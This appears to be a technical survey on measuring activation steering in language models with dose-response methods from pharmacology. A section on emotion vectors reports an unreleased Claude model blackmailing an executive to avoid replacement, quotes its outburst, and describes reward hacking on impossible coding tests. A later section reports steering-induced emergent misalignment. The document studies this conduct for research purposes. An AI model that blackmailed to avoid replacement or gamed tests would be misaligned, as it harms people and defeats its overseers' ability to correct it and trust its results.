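The ED50 is the dose that produces the therapeutic effect in half of a population, and the TD50 is the dose that causes unacceptable effects in half. The therapeutic index is the TD50 divided by the ED50. *Use of Drug Sensitisers to Improve Therapeutic Index in Cancer* (Chen, Jin and Day, 2024) reports that drug developers prefer an index above 10. Doctors still use some drugs with an index below 2, such as warfarin, for severe diseases with few other treatments. The therapeutic window is the range of doses from the lowest that works to the lowest that is toxic.

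In steering, the dose that produces half of the maximum intended effect can stand in for the ED50. The dose at which the model loses half of its coherence, or half of its score on a capability test, can stand in for the TD50.

The effect of the invented "joy" feature follows a Hill curve with a midpoint of 4 and n = 2. If the share of incoherent outputs follows a Hill curve with a midpoint of 20, the index is 20/4 = 5. The table gives two versions of this harm curve, a steep one with n = 4 and a shallow one with n = 1.

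| Dose | Wanted effect (% of maximum) | Incoherent, steep curve | Incoherent, shallow curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.01% | 9% |
| 4 | 50% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 8 | 80% | 2.5% | 29% |
| 12 | 90% | 11% | 38% |
| 20 | 96% | 50% | 50% |

The index is 5 in both cases, but dose 8 is nearly harmless on the steep curve and ruins more than a quarter of the outputs on the shallow one. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about drugs whose efficacy and toxicity curves do not align. *Ferroptosis, mitochondrial stress and redox imbalance* suggests a more conservative index, which replaces the midpoint for toxicity with the dose that causes 10% of the maximal toxic effect. That dose is 11.5 on the steep curve and 2.2 on the shallow one, so the index falls to 2.9 and 0.6 respectively. The margin of safety, which *Comparative therapeutic index, lethal time and safety margin of various toxicants*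 defines as TD1/ED99, is stricter still. Even the steep curve has a margin of only 0.16, because 1% of outputs are incoherent at dose 6.3, while reaching 99% of the wanted effect takes a dose of 40.

A steering index also depends on the prompt. In the invented persona example, putting 16 examples in the prompt lowered the midpoint from 3 to 1. If coherence is half lost at dose 6 in both cases, the index rises from 2 to 6, although the vector has the same effect on the log-odds and does the same damage to coherence. With 36 examples the midpoint is 0, so the index is undefined. Reporting the two doses is therefore safer than reporting their ratio.

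### Capability loss

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to find such a window in a large model. The team steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 sparse-autoencoder features, most of them related to social bias or politics, at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For all 29 features, accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, report much the same range for questions about biomedical research. Since the features had little in common, the loss of accuracy probably depended more on the strength of the steering than on its direction.

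In another example from the appendix, the team prompted Claude to complete a sentence about a nurse while steering with a feature for awareness of gender bias. Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At strength 5, it completed the sentence with "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At strength 12, the output was about the number of men who teach in elementary schools instead of the nurse. Most of that output was still fluent, so a test of fluency alone would have missed the failure.

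Steering affected other behaviours even inside the window. Raising the same feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Goyal and Daumé therefore divide the specificity of steering into three parts: whether it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, whether it preserves behaviours close to the target, and whether those behaviours survive a change in the type of input. An exam like MMLU tests only unrelated abilities. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* found that steering fine-tuned models against stereotypes mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, which aggregate scores did not reveal.

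Coherence is also a weak substitute for a capability test. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), steered Llama models answered 30% to 35% of questions correctly when coherence scores were near 1, and 70% to 90% when they were 5. The paper concludes that steering damages reasoning and not just style. Yet the correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual responses was about 0.30, so coherence accounted for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy, and many coherent answers were wrong. Some of the correlation may come from hard questions, which could lower both scores without any damage from steering.

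### Curves that rise and then fall

Damage to the output can make a response curve turn down even when the feature's own effect keeps growing. Suppose a judge counts only coherent outputs as joyful, and coherence follows the steep curve above. The share of outputs judged joyful is 50% at dose 4, peaks at about 74% near dose 10, then falls to 43% at dose 20 and 12% at dose 32. Among coherent outputs, the joyful share keeps rising with dose.

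Pharmacologists call a curve hormetic if low and high doses have opposite effects. Abbaraju, Robinson and Weiser (2023), in *Modeling Biphasic, Non-Sigmoidal Dose-Response Relationships*, compared two equations for such curves on data from a biochemical binding assay. The simpler one, the Brain–Cousens model, is

y = c + (d − c + f·x) / (1 + (x/e)^b)

Here x is the dose, d the response at dose zero and c the response at very high doses. The term f·x produces the initial rise, while b and e control the later fall. With f = 0 the equation becomes an ordinary S-shaped curve that falls from d to c.

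For example, let d = 10%, c = 0, f = 10, b = 4 and e = 8. The response climbs to 53% near dose 6, returns to its baseline of 10% at dose 16 and then approaches zero. Researchers who tested only doses 0 and 16 would conclude that the feature had no effect. Fitting a monotonic curve to more doses is also misleading. If the doses are 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 16, the best-fitting curve that never falls has a plateau at 35%. It understates the maximal effect by about 40% and predicts a strong effect at dose 16, where the response is back at baseline. Its midpoint is also too low, so the feature looks more potent than it is.

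The ED50 of a hormetic model differs from the midpoint used so far. It is the dose at which the response has fallen halfway from d to c. In this example that dose is about 20, whereas the response reaches half its peak effect at about 2. A steering paper that reported this ED50 as potency would be reporting the dose at which the behaviour collapses.

Abbaraju and colleagues follow the common rule of calling a curve hormetic when the 95% confidence interval for f excludes zero. The fit also needs enough doses where the curve falls. In one of their five experiments, the highest doses did not reach the bottom of the curve, which left b and the ED50 uncertain, and the other equation, the Cedergreen model, could not fit the data at all. Belz and Piepho (2012), in *Modeling Effective Dosages in Hormetic Dose-Response Studies*, tried both equations on 23 sets of plant data and found one set that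 neither could describe.

Steering often produces curves that rise and then fall. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 personas, traits and writing styles with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored each answer for the trait, for coherence and for relevance to the question. Trait scores typically peaked at low or moderate coefficients and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily toward zero. A minority of traits, mostly formatting traits, kept scoring higher as steering got stronger, which makes sense because incoherent text can still be double-spaced.

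The dose at which the curve turns also differs between models. *Same recipe, different curves* steered three open models toward formal language, with doses stated as fractions of the residual-stream norm. In Qwen2.5-7B the effect peaked at about 0.05 and then reversed. In Llama-3.1-8B it kept rising up to 0.197, the last dose before the text became incoherent. The post attributes the two shapes to the models' architectures, but it also says that Qwen's effect reversed as the text degenerated, so the main difference may be that Llama tolerated three to four times the dose. The experiment used one vector for each model and concept, which is too few to support a general claim about architectures.

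Capability followed the same pattern. At a dose of 0.044, neither model lost much accuracy. At 0.284, Llama's accuracy fell from 58% to 36% on MMLU and from 56% to 37% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen scored zero on both. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing would give about 25%, and Qwen had presumably stopped giving recognisable answers.

The third model, Mistral-7B, had an almost flat curve for formality, but its formality vector was faulty. Extracting the vector again from different subsets of the data gave directions whose cosines with one another were −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69, so they did not agree even in sign. The same model's sentiment vector was stable, with a cosine of 0.95, and did change the output. Researchers should therefore check that different samples of their data give nearly the same direction before interpreting a flat curve as low reliance.

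### Desperation, calm and anger in Claude

A curve can also reverse while the output remains coherent, because the model switches to a different behaviour. The clearest case comes from Sofroniew and colleagues' work on emotion vectors. They expressed steering strength as a fraction of the average residual-stream norm at the steered layer, and used a strength of 0.5 in the preference experiment described earlier.

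In another experiment, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant at a fictional company. The model learned from the company's emails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed someone in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Sofroniew and colleagues found that adding the "desperate" vector raised this rate and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. Subtracting "calm" led to extreme outputs, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The released model rarely blackmails anyone.

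From a baseline of 22%, adding 1.27 to the log-odds would raise the rate to 50%, but subtracting 1.27 would lower it only to 7%. So a larger change in the rate from "desperate" than from "calm" would not show that the model relies more on desperation.

The team also gave the model programming tasks whose tests it could not pass honestly. One asked for a function that sums a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The model could cheat by exploiting a pattern in the test data, a form of reward hacking. Adding "desperate" again raised the rate of cheating, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "calm" increased cheating as much as adding "desperate" did, but it also filled the model's reasoning with outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" sometimes left no sign of emotion in the text, so a judge of coherence or tone could have missed its effect entirely.

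The "angry" vector increased blackmail at moderate strengths but reduced it at high strengths, because the model instead told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten the executive with. The lower blackmail rate therefore did not mean the model was behaving better.

Suppose that in 100 runs at each of three increasing doses, the model blackmails the executive in 22, 40 and 10 runs and exposes the affair in 1, 5 and 70. Blackmail rises and then falls, but the number of runs with either harmful use of the affair rises from 23 to 45 to 80. The shape of the curve depends on which outcome the researcher counts, as it did for the word "happy" and the joy concept as a whole.

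*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) checks coherence at every dose to distinguish a switch to a new behaviour from a collapse into degenerate output. It sorts response curves into three types: monotonic, mode switch and breakdown. A mode switch requires a dose at which the original behaviour is at least 30 percentage points below its peak, fewer than 10% of outputs are degenerate, and the text's average negative log-probability per token under the unsteered model is less than twice its baseline. A researcher still has to read the outputs to identify the new behaviour.

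### Setting the validity ceiling

The validity ceiling is the dose above which a response no longer counts as evidence about the feature. Researchers have set dose limits in several ways, and these methods can give different values.

Coherence scores are the most common basis for deciding which doses to exclude. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026) tested 224 combinations of layer and strength, with strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 of the residual norm, and kept those whose continuations had an average coherence score above 2.5. Passages from Joseph Conrad's novel *Typhoon* scored 4.91 with the same judge. The threshold was low because steering worked best in the middle layers at strengths that already harmed coherence. It may be reasonable for generating text in a chosen style, but it is too lenient for measuring what a feature normally does.

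*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering methods at a fixed coherence score instead of a fixed dose, which allows a fair comparison even when their coefficients have different units. For each method, it searches for the coefficient that gives the target coherence, then interpolates the trait score at that point. The search repeatedly halves the range of possible coefficients, so it can fail if coherence does not fall steadily with dose.

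Log-probabilities take less compute than a judge. They can measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary text, which shows general damage, or how probable the steered output is under the unsteered model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that, with uniform steering, cross-entropy rose with the coefficient, in step with the loss of coherence measured by the judge. But successful steering also makes the output less probable under the unsteered model, since its purpose is to produce text that the model would not otherwise write. Repetitive text can be probable despite being degraded, because a word that has already appeared ten times is easy to predict.

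Khan and colleagues therefore used separate rules for different failures. They removed an output if it had fewer than five tokens, contained the same token more than 15 times in a row, or had an average log-probability per token below −5 under the unsteered model. The last rule is very permissive because it allows a typical token probability as low as 0.7%. By comparison, if ordinary outputs average −1 (a typical probability of 37%), the limit in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* would be −2 (14%).

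Another possible ceiling, from the random-direction control, is the dose at which random vectors of the same length start to change the response about as much as the feature does. Researchers need to measure coherence for the random vectors too. A blackmail rate of zero under random steering does not show that the disturbance was harmless, because a model that produces only gibberish would also have a rate of zero.

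A dose should pass both a coherence test, which checks that the text still makes sense, and a comparison with random directions, which checks that the effect is specific to the feature. Passing one test does not imply passing the other. Researchers should choose the thresholds for both before they see the response curve, because otherwise they could set the maximum dose wherever the curve looks best.

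### Scoring only the coherent outputs

Many studies leave out damaged text. This can bias the dose-response curve, because the outputs that stay coherent may come from prompts on which steering had the least effect.

Excluding incoherent outputs can make the measured rate of a behaviour fall even when the feature's effect grows in every group of prompts. Suppose 100 of 200 prompts are sensitive to a feature. At dose 4 every output is coherent, and the behaviour appears on 60 of the sensitive prompts and 4 of the others, a rate of 32%. At dose 8 it would appear on 80 and 10, a rate of 45%, but 90% of the outputs from sensitive prompts are now incoherent, against 10% of the rest. If coherence is unrelated to the behaviour within each group, 100 coherent outputs remain and 17 of them show the behaviour, a rate of 17%. Clinical trials have the same problem when they measure quality of life only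 in the patients who survive.

Counting incoherent outputs as failures does not solve the problem, because it can make an incoherent model look safe. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and averaged the resulting change in its activations. They added this vector to the original model at several strengths and gave it 313 harmful requests. The share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0.3% at strength 1 to 37% at 2.5, then fell to 13% at 3 and zero at 5. Cao and colleagues warn against interpreting the fall as a return to safe behaviour, since the model had stopped producing sensible text.

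The table compares the two ways of counting. The last column gives the range of possible rates if every answer had been coherent. It runs from the case where none of the incoherent answers would have been harmful to the case where all of them would have been.

| Strength | Coherent answers | Harmful and coherent | Share of all answers | Share of coherent answers | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
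| 1 | 313 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 63 | 40 | 13% | 63% | 13% to 93% |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% to 99% |

At strength 3, the harmful share is 13% or 63% depending on the method, and it is impossible to tell from the data which is closer to the feature's effect. At strength 5, the data give almost no information about that effect. The width of the possible range always equals the share of incoherent answers. Khan and colleagues looked for a change of ten percentage points in the refusal rate, but their filter removed about 24% of outputs at layer 20. The bias from filtering could be larger than the change they looked for, although it matters less if most of the removed outputs came from the highest coefficients.

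A researcher who can accept an uncertainty of five percentage points can therefore set the ceiling at the dose where 5% of outputs are incoherent. For the joy feature with the steep harm curve, that dose is 9.6, where the feature reaches 85% of its maximal effect. With the shallow curve, the ceiling is 1.1, where the feature reaches only 6% of its maximal effect, so no fit to the valid doses could establish the plateau.

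## Turning a curve into a measure of reliance

Several scores that are easy to compute from a response curve seem to measure reliance, but each is misleading in at least one simple case.

### What reliance is

Reliance is how much a behaviour would change if a feature the model represents had a different value. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, distinguish reliance from encoding and expression. A model encodes a concept if a classifier can read the concept from the model's activations. A system that screens résumés may encode applicants' gender without gender affecting their scores. Expression is how much of a concept is present in the model's activations or output. A model that refuses a harmful request has to rely on recognising the harm, yet its answer contains nothing harmful.

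Steerability is a separate property, which the steerability score measures by how far added doses shift the log-odds, whether or not ordinary text ever moves the feature that far.

The definition of reliance also needs a contrast between two levels of the feature. A behaviour can depend on a feature being present but not change when its level goes from high to very high, just as a house fire depends on oxygen but differences in oxygen between houses do not explain why some burn down. A figure for reliance is therefore incomplete unless its author states both levels, such as the native level and the average level in text that lacks the property.

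### Attribution measures on the response curve

Fel and colleagues train models not to rely on chosen concepts. They need a measure of reliance that training can lower, and they take seven candidates from research on attribution, which studies how much each part of an input contributes to an output. Each candidate measures how a readout, such as the logit of one class, responds to changes in the activation along the concept's direction.

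All seven can be described using a response curve. Let a be the feature's native level on some input, and let R(x) be the readout when the feature's level is x and the rest of the activation stays the same. Adding a dose d then gives a readout of R(a + d), and R′ is the slope of the curve.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | R′(a) | Slope at the native level |
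| Gradient × input | a · R′(a) | Effect of removal, if the curve were straight |
| Integrated gradients | a · (average of R′ from 0 to a) | Average slope times distance |
| Deletion | R(a) − R(0) | Effect of removal |
| SmoothGrad | average of R′ near a | Average slope around the native level |
| Noise | R(a + ξ) − R(a) | Effect of a random dose ξ |
| Shuffle | R(ã) − R(a) | Effect of swapping in another input's level ã |

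(SmoothGrad adds its noise in every direction, so it averages over slightly different curves as well as along this one.)

Integrated gradients and deletion give the same quantity here, because the average slope between 0 and a, times the distance a, is the total rise. Gradient × input only approximates that rise. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, derive it as the first-order estimate of what happens when an activation drops to zero, and use it to find the layer that matters most for predicting each token. It takes less compute than deletion, because one backward pass gives the estimate for thousands of features at once, whereas deletion needs a separate run for each.

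If the readout is affine, meaning a weighted sum w·z + b of the activation's entries plus a constant, the curve is a straight line with slope w·v, where v is the feature's direction. Fel and colleagues square each measure and average it over inputs. They prove that for an affine readout every measure then equals c(w·v)², where c is

- 1 for gradient and SmoothGrad
- the average of a² for gradient × input, integrated gradients and deletion
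- the variance of the random dose for noise
- twice the variance of a for shuffle

So all seven are zero when the readout ignores the feature, and only then, provided that the feature varies at all.

The gradient and the shuffle measure give different sizes for the reliance. Suppose w·v is 0.5 for two features whose native levels average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 for one and 0.2 for the other. The squared gradient is 0.25 for both. The squared shuffle measure is 2 for the first and 0.02 for the second, a hundredfold difference, because the first feature's level varies ten times as much on ordinary text. The shuffle measure is better for judging reliance.

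Deletion has a different weakness, because its score also depends on the feature's average level. If the first feature's native levels averaged 6 instead of zero, with the same readout and the same variation between inputs, the average of a² would rise from 4 to 40 and the squared deletion score from 1 to 10. The proof avoids this by centring the activations first, and an experiment can avoid it by clamping the feature to the neutral average.

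The shuffle measure must use squaring because swaps that raise the level cancel swaps that lower it, making the plain average zero. Squaring also discards the sign, so an author who wants to show whether the feature encourages or discourages the behaviour has to report that separately.

### Four test cases

Real readouts are rarely affine, so four invented cases show how the scores behave when the curve bends. In each case, the response is a rate between 0 and 1, and native levels have a standard deviation of 1.

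- Linear: the response is 0.02x, and the native level is 5.
- Saturated: the response is logistic with steepness k = 2 and midpoint m = 1, and the native level is 5.
- Distant: the response is logistic with k = 1 and m = 10, and the native level is 1.
- Redundant: two features both have a native level of 5, and the response follows the saturated curve for whichever level is higher. The scores are for one feature while the other stays at 5.

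The native range in the table extends two standard deviations on either side of the native level. The last row gives the area under the curve divided by 20, which is the average rise above baseline over added doses from 0 to 20.

| Score | Linear | Saturated | Distant | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at native level | 0.02 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 upward, 0 downward |
| Effect of removal | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.0001 | 0 |
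| Effect across native range | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| Midpoint minus native level, in standard deviations | none | −4 | +9 | none |
| Average effect of doses 0 to 20 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 0.55 | 0.0003 |

The slope underestimates reliance in the saturated case. At a level of 5 the curve is almost flat, so a small change in the feature barely affects the response, but removing the feature lowers the response from nearly 1 to 0.12. Gradient × input multiplies this slope by the feature's level, so it also underestimates the effect, predicting a drop of 0.003 instead of 0.88.

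Measuring the response in log-odds fixes this problem. In the saturated case, the log-odds are 2(x − 1), a straight line with a slope of 2, and removing the feature lowers them by 10. The slope would still fail if the log-odds levelled off too.

Log-odds make the distant feature look more important than it is in practice. Removing the feature lowers the log-odds by 1, which is a real influence on the computation, but the rate only falls from 0.012% to 0.005%. It makes sense to report the effect of removal on both scales.

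The effect across the native range depends on which prompts are used to measure that range. It is only 0.02 in the saturated case because every level from 3 to 7 lies on the plateau. If half of the prompts lacked the property and had a level of 0, the range would include the steep part of the curve and the effect would be 0.88. A researcher who collects only prompts that show the property will therefore miss that the behaviour depends on whether the property is present.

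A midpoint expressed in native units shows whether ordinary text reaches the levels at which steering takes effect. The distant feature's midpoint is nine standard deviations above the native level, which is higher than ordinary text reaches, so a strong steering effect there is little evidence that the model relies on the feature. However, the midpoint does not measure the size of an effect, and a straight line has no midpoint.

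The area under the curve is the worst of the five scores. It ranks the distant feature first, although the behaviour hardly depends on that feature, and ranks the saturated feature near the bottom. The score also depends heavily on which doses the experimenter chooses. If the highest dose were 5 instead of 20, the distant feature's average would fall from 0.55 to 0.003.

### Redundancy, necessity and sufficiency

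The effect of removal is a sensible measure of reliance in the first three cases but fails in the redundant one. Removing either feature alone changes nothing, so neither is necessary for the behaviour, but removing both lowers the response by 0.88. Each feature is also sufficient, because raising either one to 5 restores the behaviour on a prompt where both levels are 0.

If the response followed the lower of the two levels instead, each feature would be necessary and neither would be sufficient. Removing either one would lower the response by 0.88, and the two effects would add up to 1.76, which is more than the response could fall. Adding the effects of single removals is therefore not a reliable way to measure how much a behaviour relies on a group of features.

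One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over every possible order of removal. In both versions of the example, it gives each feature 0.44, half of the joint effect, so it doesn't show whether the features are substitutes or partners. Reporting the effects of single and joint removals separately keeps that information. Testing every combination is feasible only for small groups, because 20 features have more than a million combinations.

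In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma-3-4B represents the default assistant and the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single sparse-autoencoder latent rarely changed a behaviour they knew was tied to it. They give two explanations. An autoencoder often splits one feature across several latents, so the others still carry it, and the model can recover the same information from another token. Besides this redundancy, later layers may actively compensate for an ablation.

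They therefore chose steering, which works even when several latents carry the same feature. They steered at plus and minus twice each latent's peak activation, which they acknowledge takes the model outside its normal range. They also acknowledge that a single strength cannot show how the effect depends on dose, and they warn against treating the latents they link to immersive role-play as necessary or sufficient for it. In the test cases, ablating one feature at a time misses redundant features, and strong steering makes distant features look important.

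### From steering to reliance

Many papers argue that a model relies on a feature because steering with it changes behaviour. The full argument needs several more premises:

1. Steering along a direction changes the behaviour.
2. Other directions of the same length do not change it in the same way.
3. The direction is the one along which activations move when the concept changes.
4. The effect occurs at levels that ordinary inputs produce.
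5. Later layers use the steered value as they would use a natural one.
6. The behaviour on ordinary inputs would change if the feature were absent.

Steering experiments usually establish the first premise. Whether the effect is specific to the direction depends on how strictly researchers define an effect. Danilov and colleagues kept a latent only if an AI judge found a consistent change in at least 10 of 12 outputs in two or more groups. When they tried 50 random directions at each of three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% passed, so having a visible effect was not specific to the real latents. The kind of effect was specific, because the random directions mostly produced vague effects and none made a character behave like the assistant, as some of the real latents did.

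The choice of direction matters because the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction in which the concept moves activations. Fel and colleagues call the first a filter and the second a pattern, following earlier work in neuroimaging. A linear probe finds the filter, while a difference of means finds the pattern if the two sets of inputs differ only in the concept.

Suppose activations have two entries, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. The concept changes only the first entry, so the pattern is (1, 0). The best linear probe points along (1, −0.8), because subtracting the second entry cancels noise that the two entries share. A readout that uses only the second entry does not depend on the concept, but steering along the probe's direction would change it, which could be mistaken for reliance. A readout with weights (0.8, 1) does depend on the concept,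 but steering along the probe's direction would hide this by having no effect, since 0.8 × 1 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.

The size of the dose is often the weakest point of the argument. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) compared steering vectors with natural changes in models' activations. They gave a Qwen model examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model examples of translating English into Spanish. They then shuffled the answers in the examples to obscure the task and tried to restore the correct behaviour by steering. The natural change was the difference between the final token's activations on the correct and shuffled prompts.

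The vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They produced 54% and 82% of the gain from copying the correct prompt's final-token activations into the steered layer and every later one. Shortened to the median natural length, they produced 0.7% and 1.7%. The Qwen figure is what a straight line would give, since 54% divided by 77 is 0.7%. The Qwen vector therefore had about the same weak effect per unit of length at both doses, and it needed a very large dose to produce a large gain.

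Copying the correct prompt's activation at the steered layer alone also did almost nothing, so the model may represent the task at other tokens or compute it in later layers. In Qwen, the effect was also not specific to the intended direction, since three other meaningful directions of the same length worked slightly better. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there, so we cannot tell from the figures how common such large doses are.

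A dose of natural size can still change a model's output through a mechanism that natural inputs never use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, construct a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its hidden units adds the first two entries of the activation, subtracts the last two and outputs zero if the result is negative. This unit outputs zero on every natural input from either class. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's output to 0.5. The network now answers A, as an experimenter would expect, but only because this unit is active.

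Grant and colleagues do not regard every unnatural activation as a problem, because the unnatural part cannot affect the result if later layers are insensitive to it. They also show that an intervention can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another, which is a reason to repeat a steering experiment on varied prompts.

A stronger test is whether the model computes with the new value. Suppose a model stores a running total of 3 and a researcher changes it to 7. If the next instruction is to add 2, the model should answer 9, and if it is to double the total, the model should answer 14. A vector that only makes the answer 9 more likely would do so for both instructions.

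Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. They then altered the model's internal representation of the part of the state that depended on the order of the moves, without changing the written text. In two versions of the task, the model's next state followed from the altered value 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the upcoming move, the answer changed to match. This is good evidence that later layers use the stored value, but the test requires a task with a known rule, which concepts such as joy or formality do not have.

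### Features a probe reads and features the model uses

Testing the last premise requires removing features, and a study of truthfulness shows how much the choice of features matters. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-2-9B judge factual statements true or false under an instruction to deceive. A known linear probe for truth separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They ranked the 16,384 latents of a sparse autoencoder twice, first by how closely each latent's direction aligned with the probe and then by the gradient of the model's True-minus-False logit margin. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings.

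They then ablated sets of 16 latents and counted how often the model's answer flipped. The answers remained valid throughout.

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe, allowing for activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Steepest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
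| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The latents closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's reading more than the latents high in both rankings did, but they flipped half as many answers. A large effect on a probe is therefore poor evidence of an effect on behaviour.

The weak result for the latents with the steepest gradients is consistent with the saturated and distant cases. Ablating a latent that is almost inactive changes little, even if its gradient is steep. Multiplying each gradient by the latent's activation would have estimated the effect of ablation more directly. The method that selected the most effective set also used activation.

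The paper's title overstates its evidence. Ablating the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model does use what the probe detects, and the probe helped to find the most effective latents when the ranking also took activation into account. Ranking latents by direction alone failed. The comparison also favours latents that rank highly for both the probe and the gradient, because the gradient ranking uses the same margin that determines whether an answer flips. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked latents on half of the statements and ablated them on the other half, latents high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, against 8.5% for those that ranked highly only for the probe. The experiment covers one model, one layer and one task.

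Flips are a quantal (all-or-nothing) response, so a statement with a large margin can shift a lot without flipping. This may be why two of the twelve categories of statements showed no flips.

The number of ablated latents can serve as a dose, and the resulting curve reverses. As the team removed more of the latents high in both rankings, flips rose to 31% at 96 latents, then fell to 10% at 126. The average margin fell from 2.28 to 0.10, then rose to 1.87. The last 30 latents pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them cancelled much of the earlier effect. Testing only the removal of all 126 would have suggested that the behaviour relies little on the group.

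### When the concept moves

A score near zero can also mean that the concept now lies along another direction. Fel and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds, an image set for testing whether a model can tell land birds from water birds. They gave every water bird in the training images a water background and every land bird a land background, so a model could succeed by looking only at the background. An ordinarily trained DINOv2 vision model got 51.6% right on its worst combination of bird and background.

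The team then penalised the model's reliance on the direction that separated water from land backgrounds. Keeping this direction fixed improved accuracy, but the model's representation of the background shifted to a new direction during training. The readout no longer responded to changes along the old direction, so a response curve for that direction would have been flat even though the background could still affect the answer through the new one. When the team recomputed the direction every 100 training steps, the penalty kept targeting the background, and accuracy in the worst combination reached 93% to 97.7%, depending on the measure of reliance.

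Training penalized the model for using the old direction, which strongly favoured moving the concept to a new one. Without such a penalty, a concept may keep its direction, but anyone comparing reliance between two versions of a model should still estimate the direction separately in each.

Penalties based on gradient × input are also ambiguous because the measure is a product. The model can lower it by responding less to the background or by representing the background more weakly. With the updated direction, the model's representation weakened, and the activations for water and land backgrounds merged. Under the plain gradient penalty, the activations stayed separate and the original probe could still decode the background. The effect of removal can fall for the same two reasons, and authors can distinguish them by also reporting the native levels and the slope.

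The concept can also be encoded only nonlinearly. The team applied LEACE, which removes the difference in mean activations between the two backgrounds, at the ninth layer. Even a newly trained linear probe there then did little better than chance, but a nonlinear probe still identified the background almost perfectly, and linear probes worked again within two layers. Steering or ablation along a difference of means at the ninth layer could not have tested reliance on the background, because no difference of means remained.

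## Choosing doses and fitting the curve

All the measures of reliance above assume that the researcher knows the response curve. But an experiment gives only counts or averages at a few doses, and how well the researcher can estimate the curve from them depends largely on which doses were chosen.

### The pilot sweep and the dose grid

A small pilot shows where the response rises. Suppose a researcher steers a model along an "apology" direction and counts the outputs that contain an apology. With 20 prompts at each of the doses 0, 0.25, 1, 4, 16 and 64, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 10, 18 and 19, so most of the rise is between doses 1 and 16. At dose 64, most outputs just repeat the word "sorry", so that dose is above the validity ceiling.

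The main experiment then uses 200 prompts at doses 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Doubling the dose spaces the points evenly on a logarithmic axis, which suits a Hill curve. If the pilot had suggested that log-odds rise in proportion to the dose, evenly spaced doses on both sides of zero would have been better.

The outer doses mainly determine the plateaus, and the inner ones determine the midpoint and slope. Sebaugh (2011), in *Guidelines for accurate EC50/IC50 estimation*, recommends reporting a midpoint only if at least two doses lie beyond each bend, the point where the steep part of the curve turns into a plateau. The upper bend of the apology curve is near dose 8, so only dose 16 is clearly beyond it. A cautious researcher would add dose 32 if the outputs at that dose were still coherent.

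*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* requires at least five doses that span at least a fourfold range, with the fitted midpoint inside that range. Only one of 25 pairs of dose grids from an earlier study met this rule. One of the failures shows that the placement of doses matters as well as their number. A Llama model's response rate was 72% at dose 4 and zero at doses 8, 12, 16 and 32. The whole drop happened between 4 and 8, where there was no data, so more doses above 8 would not have helped locate the midpoint.

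### Random directions as a placebo

Several of the studies above use random directions of the same length as a placebo control for steering. This control is needed at every dose, because a disturbance that doesn't affect the output at dose 4 may change it at dose 16.

The number of random directions limits how strong the evidence can be. With five random directions, an apology direction that was no different from a random one would still have the largest effect one time in six. With 19 random directions, this chance falls to one in 20.

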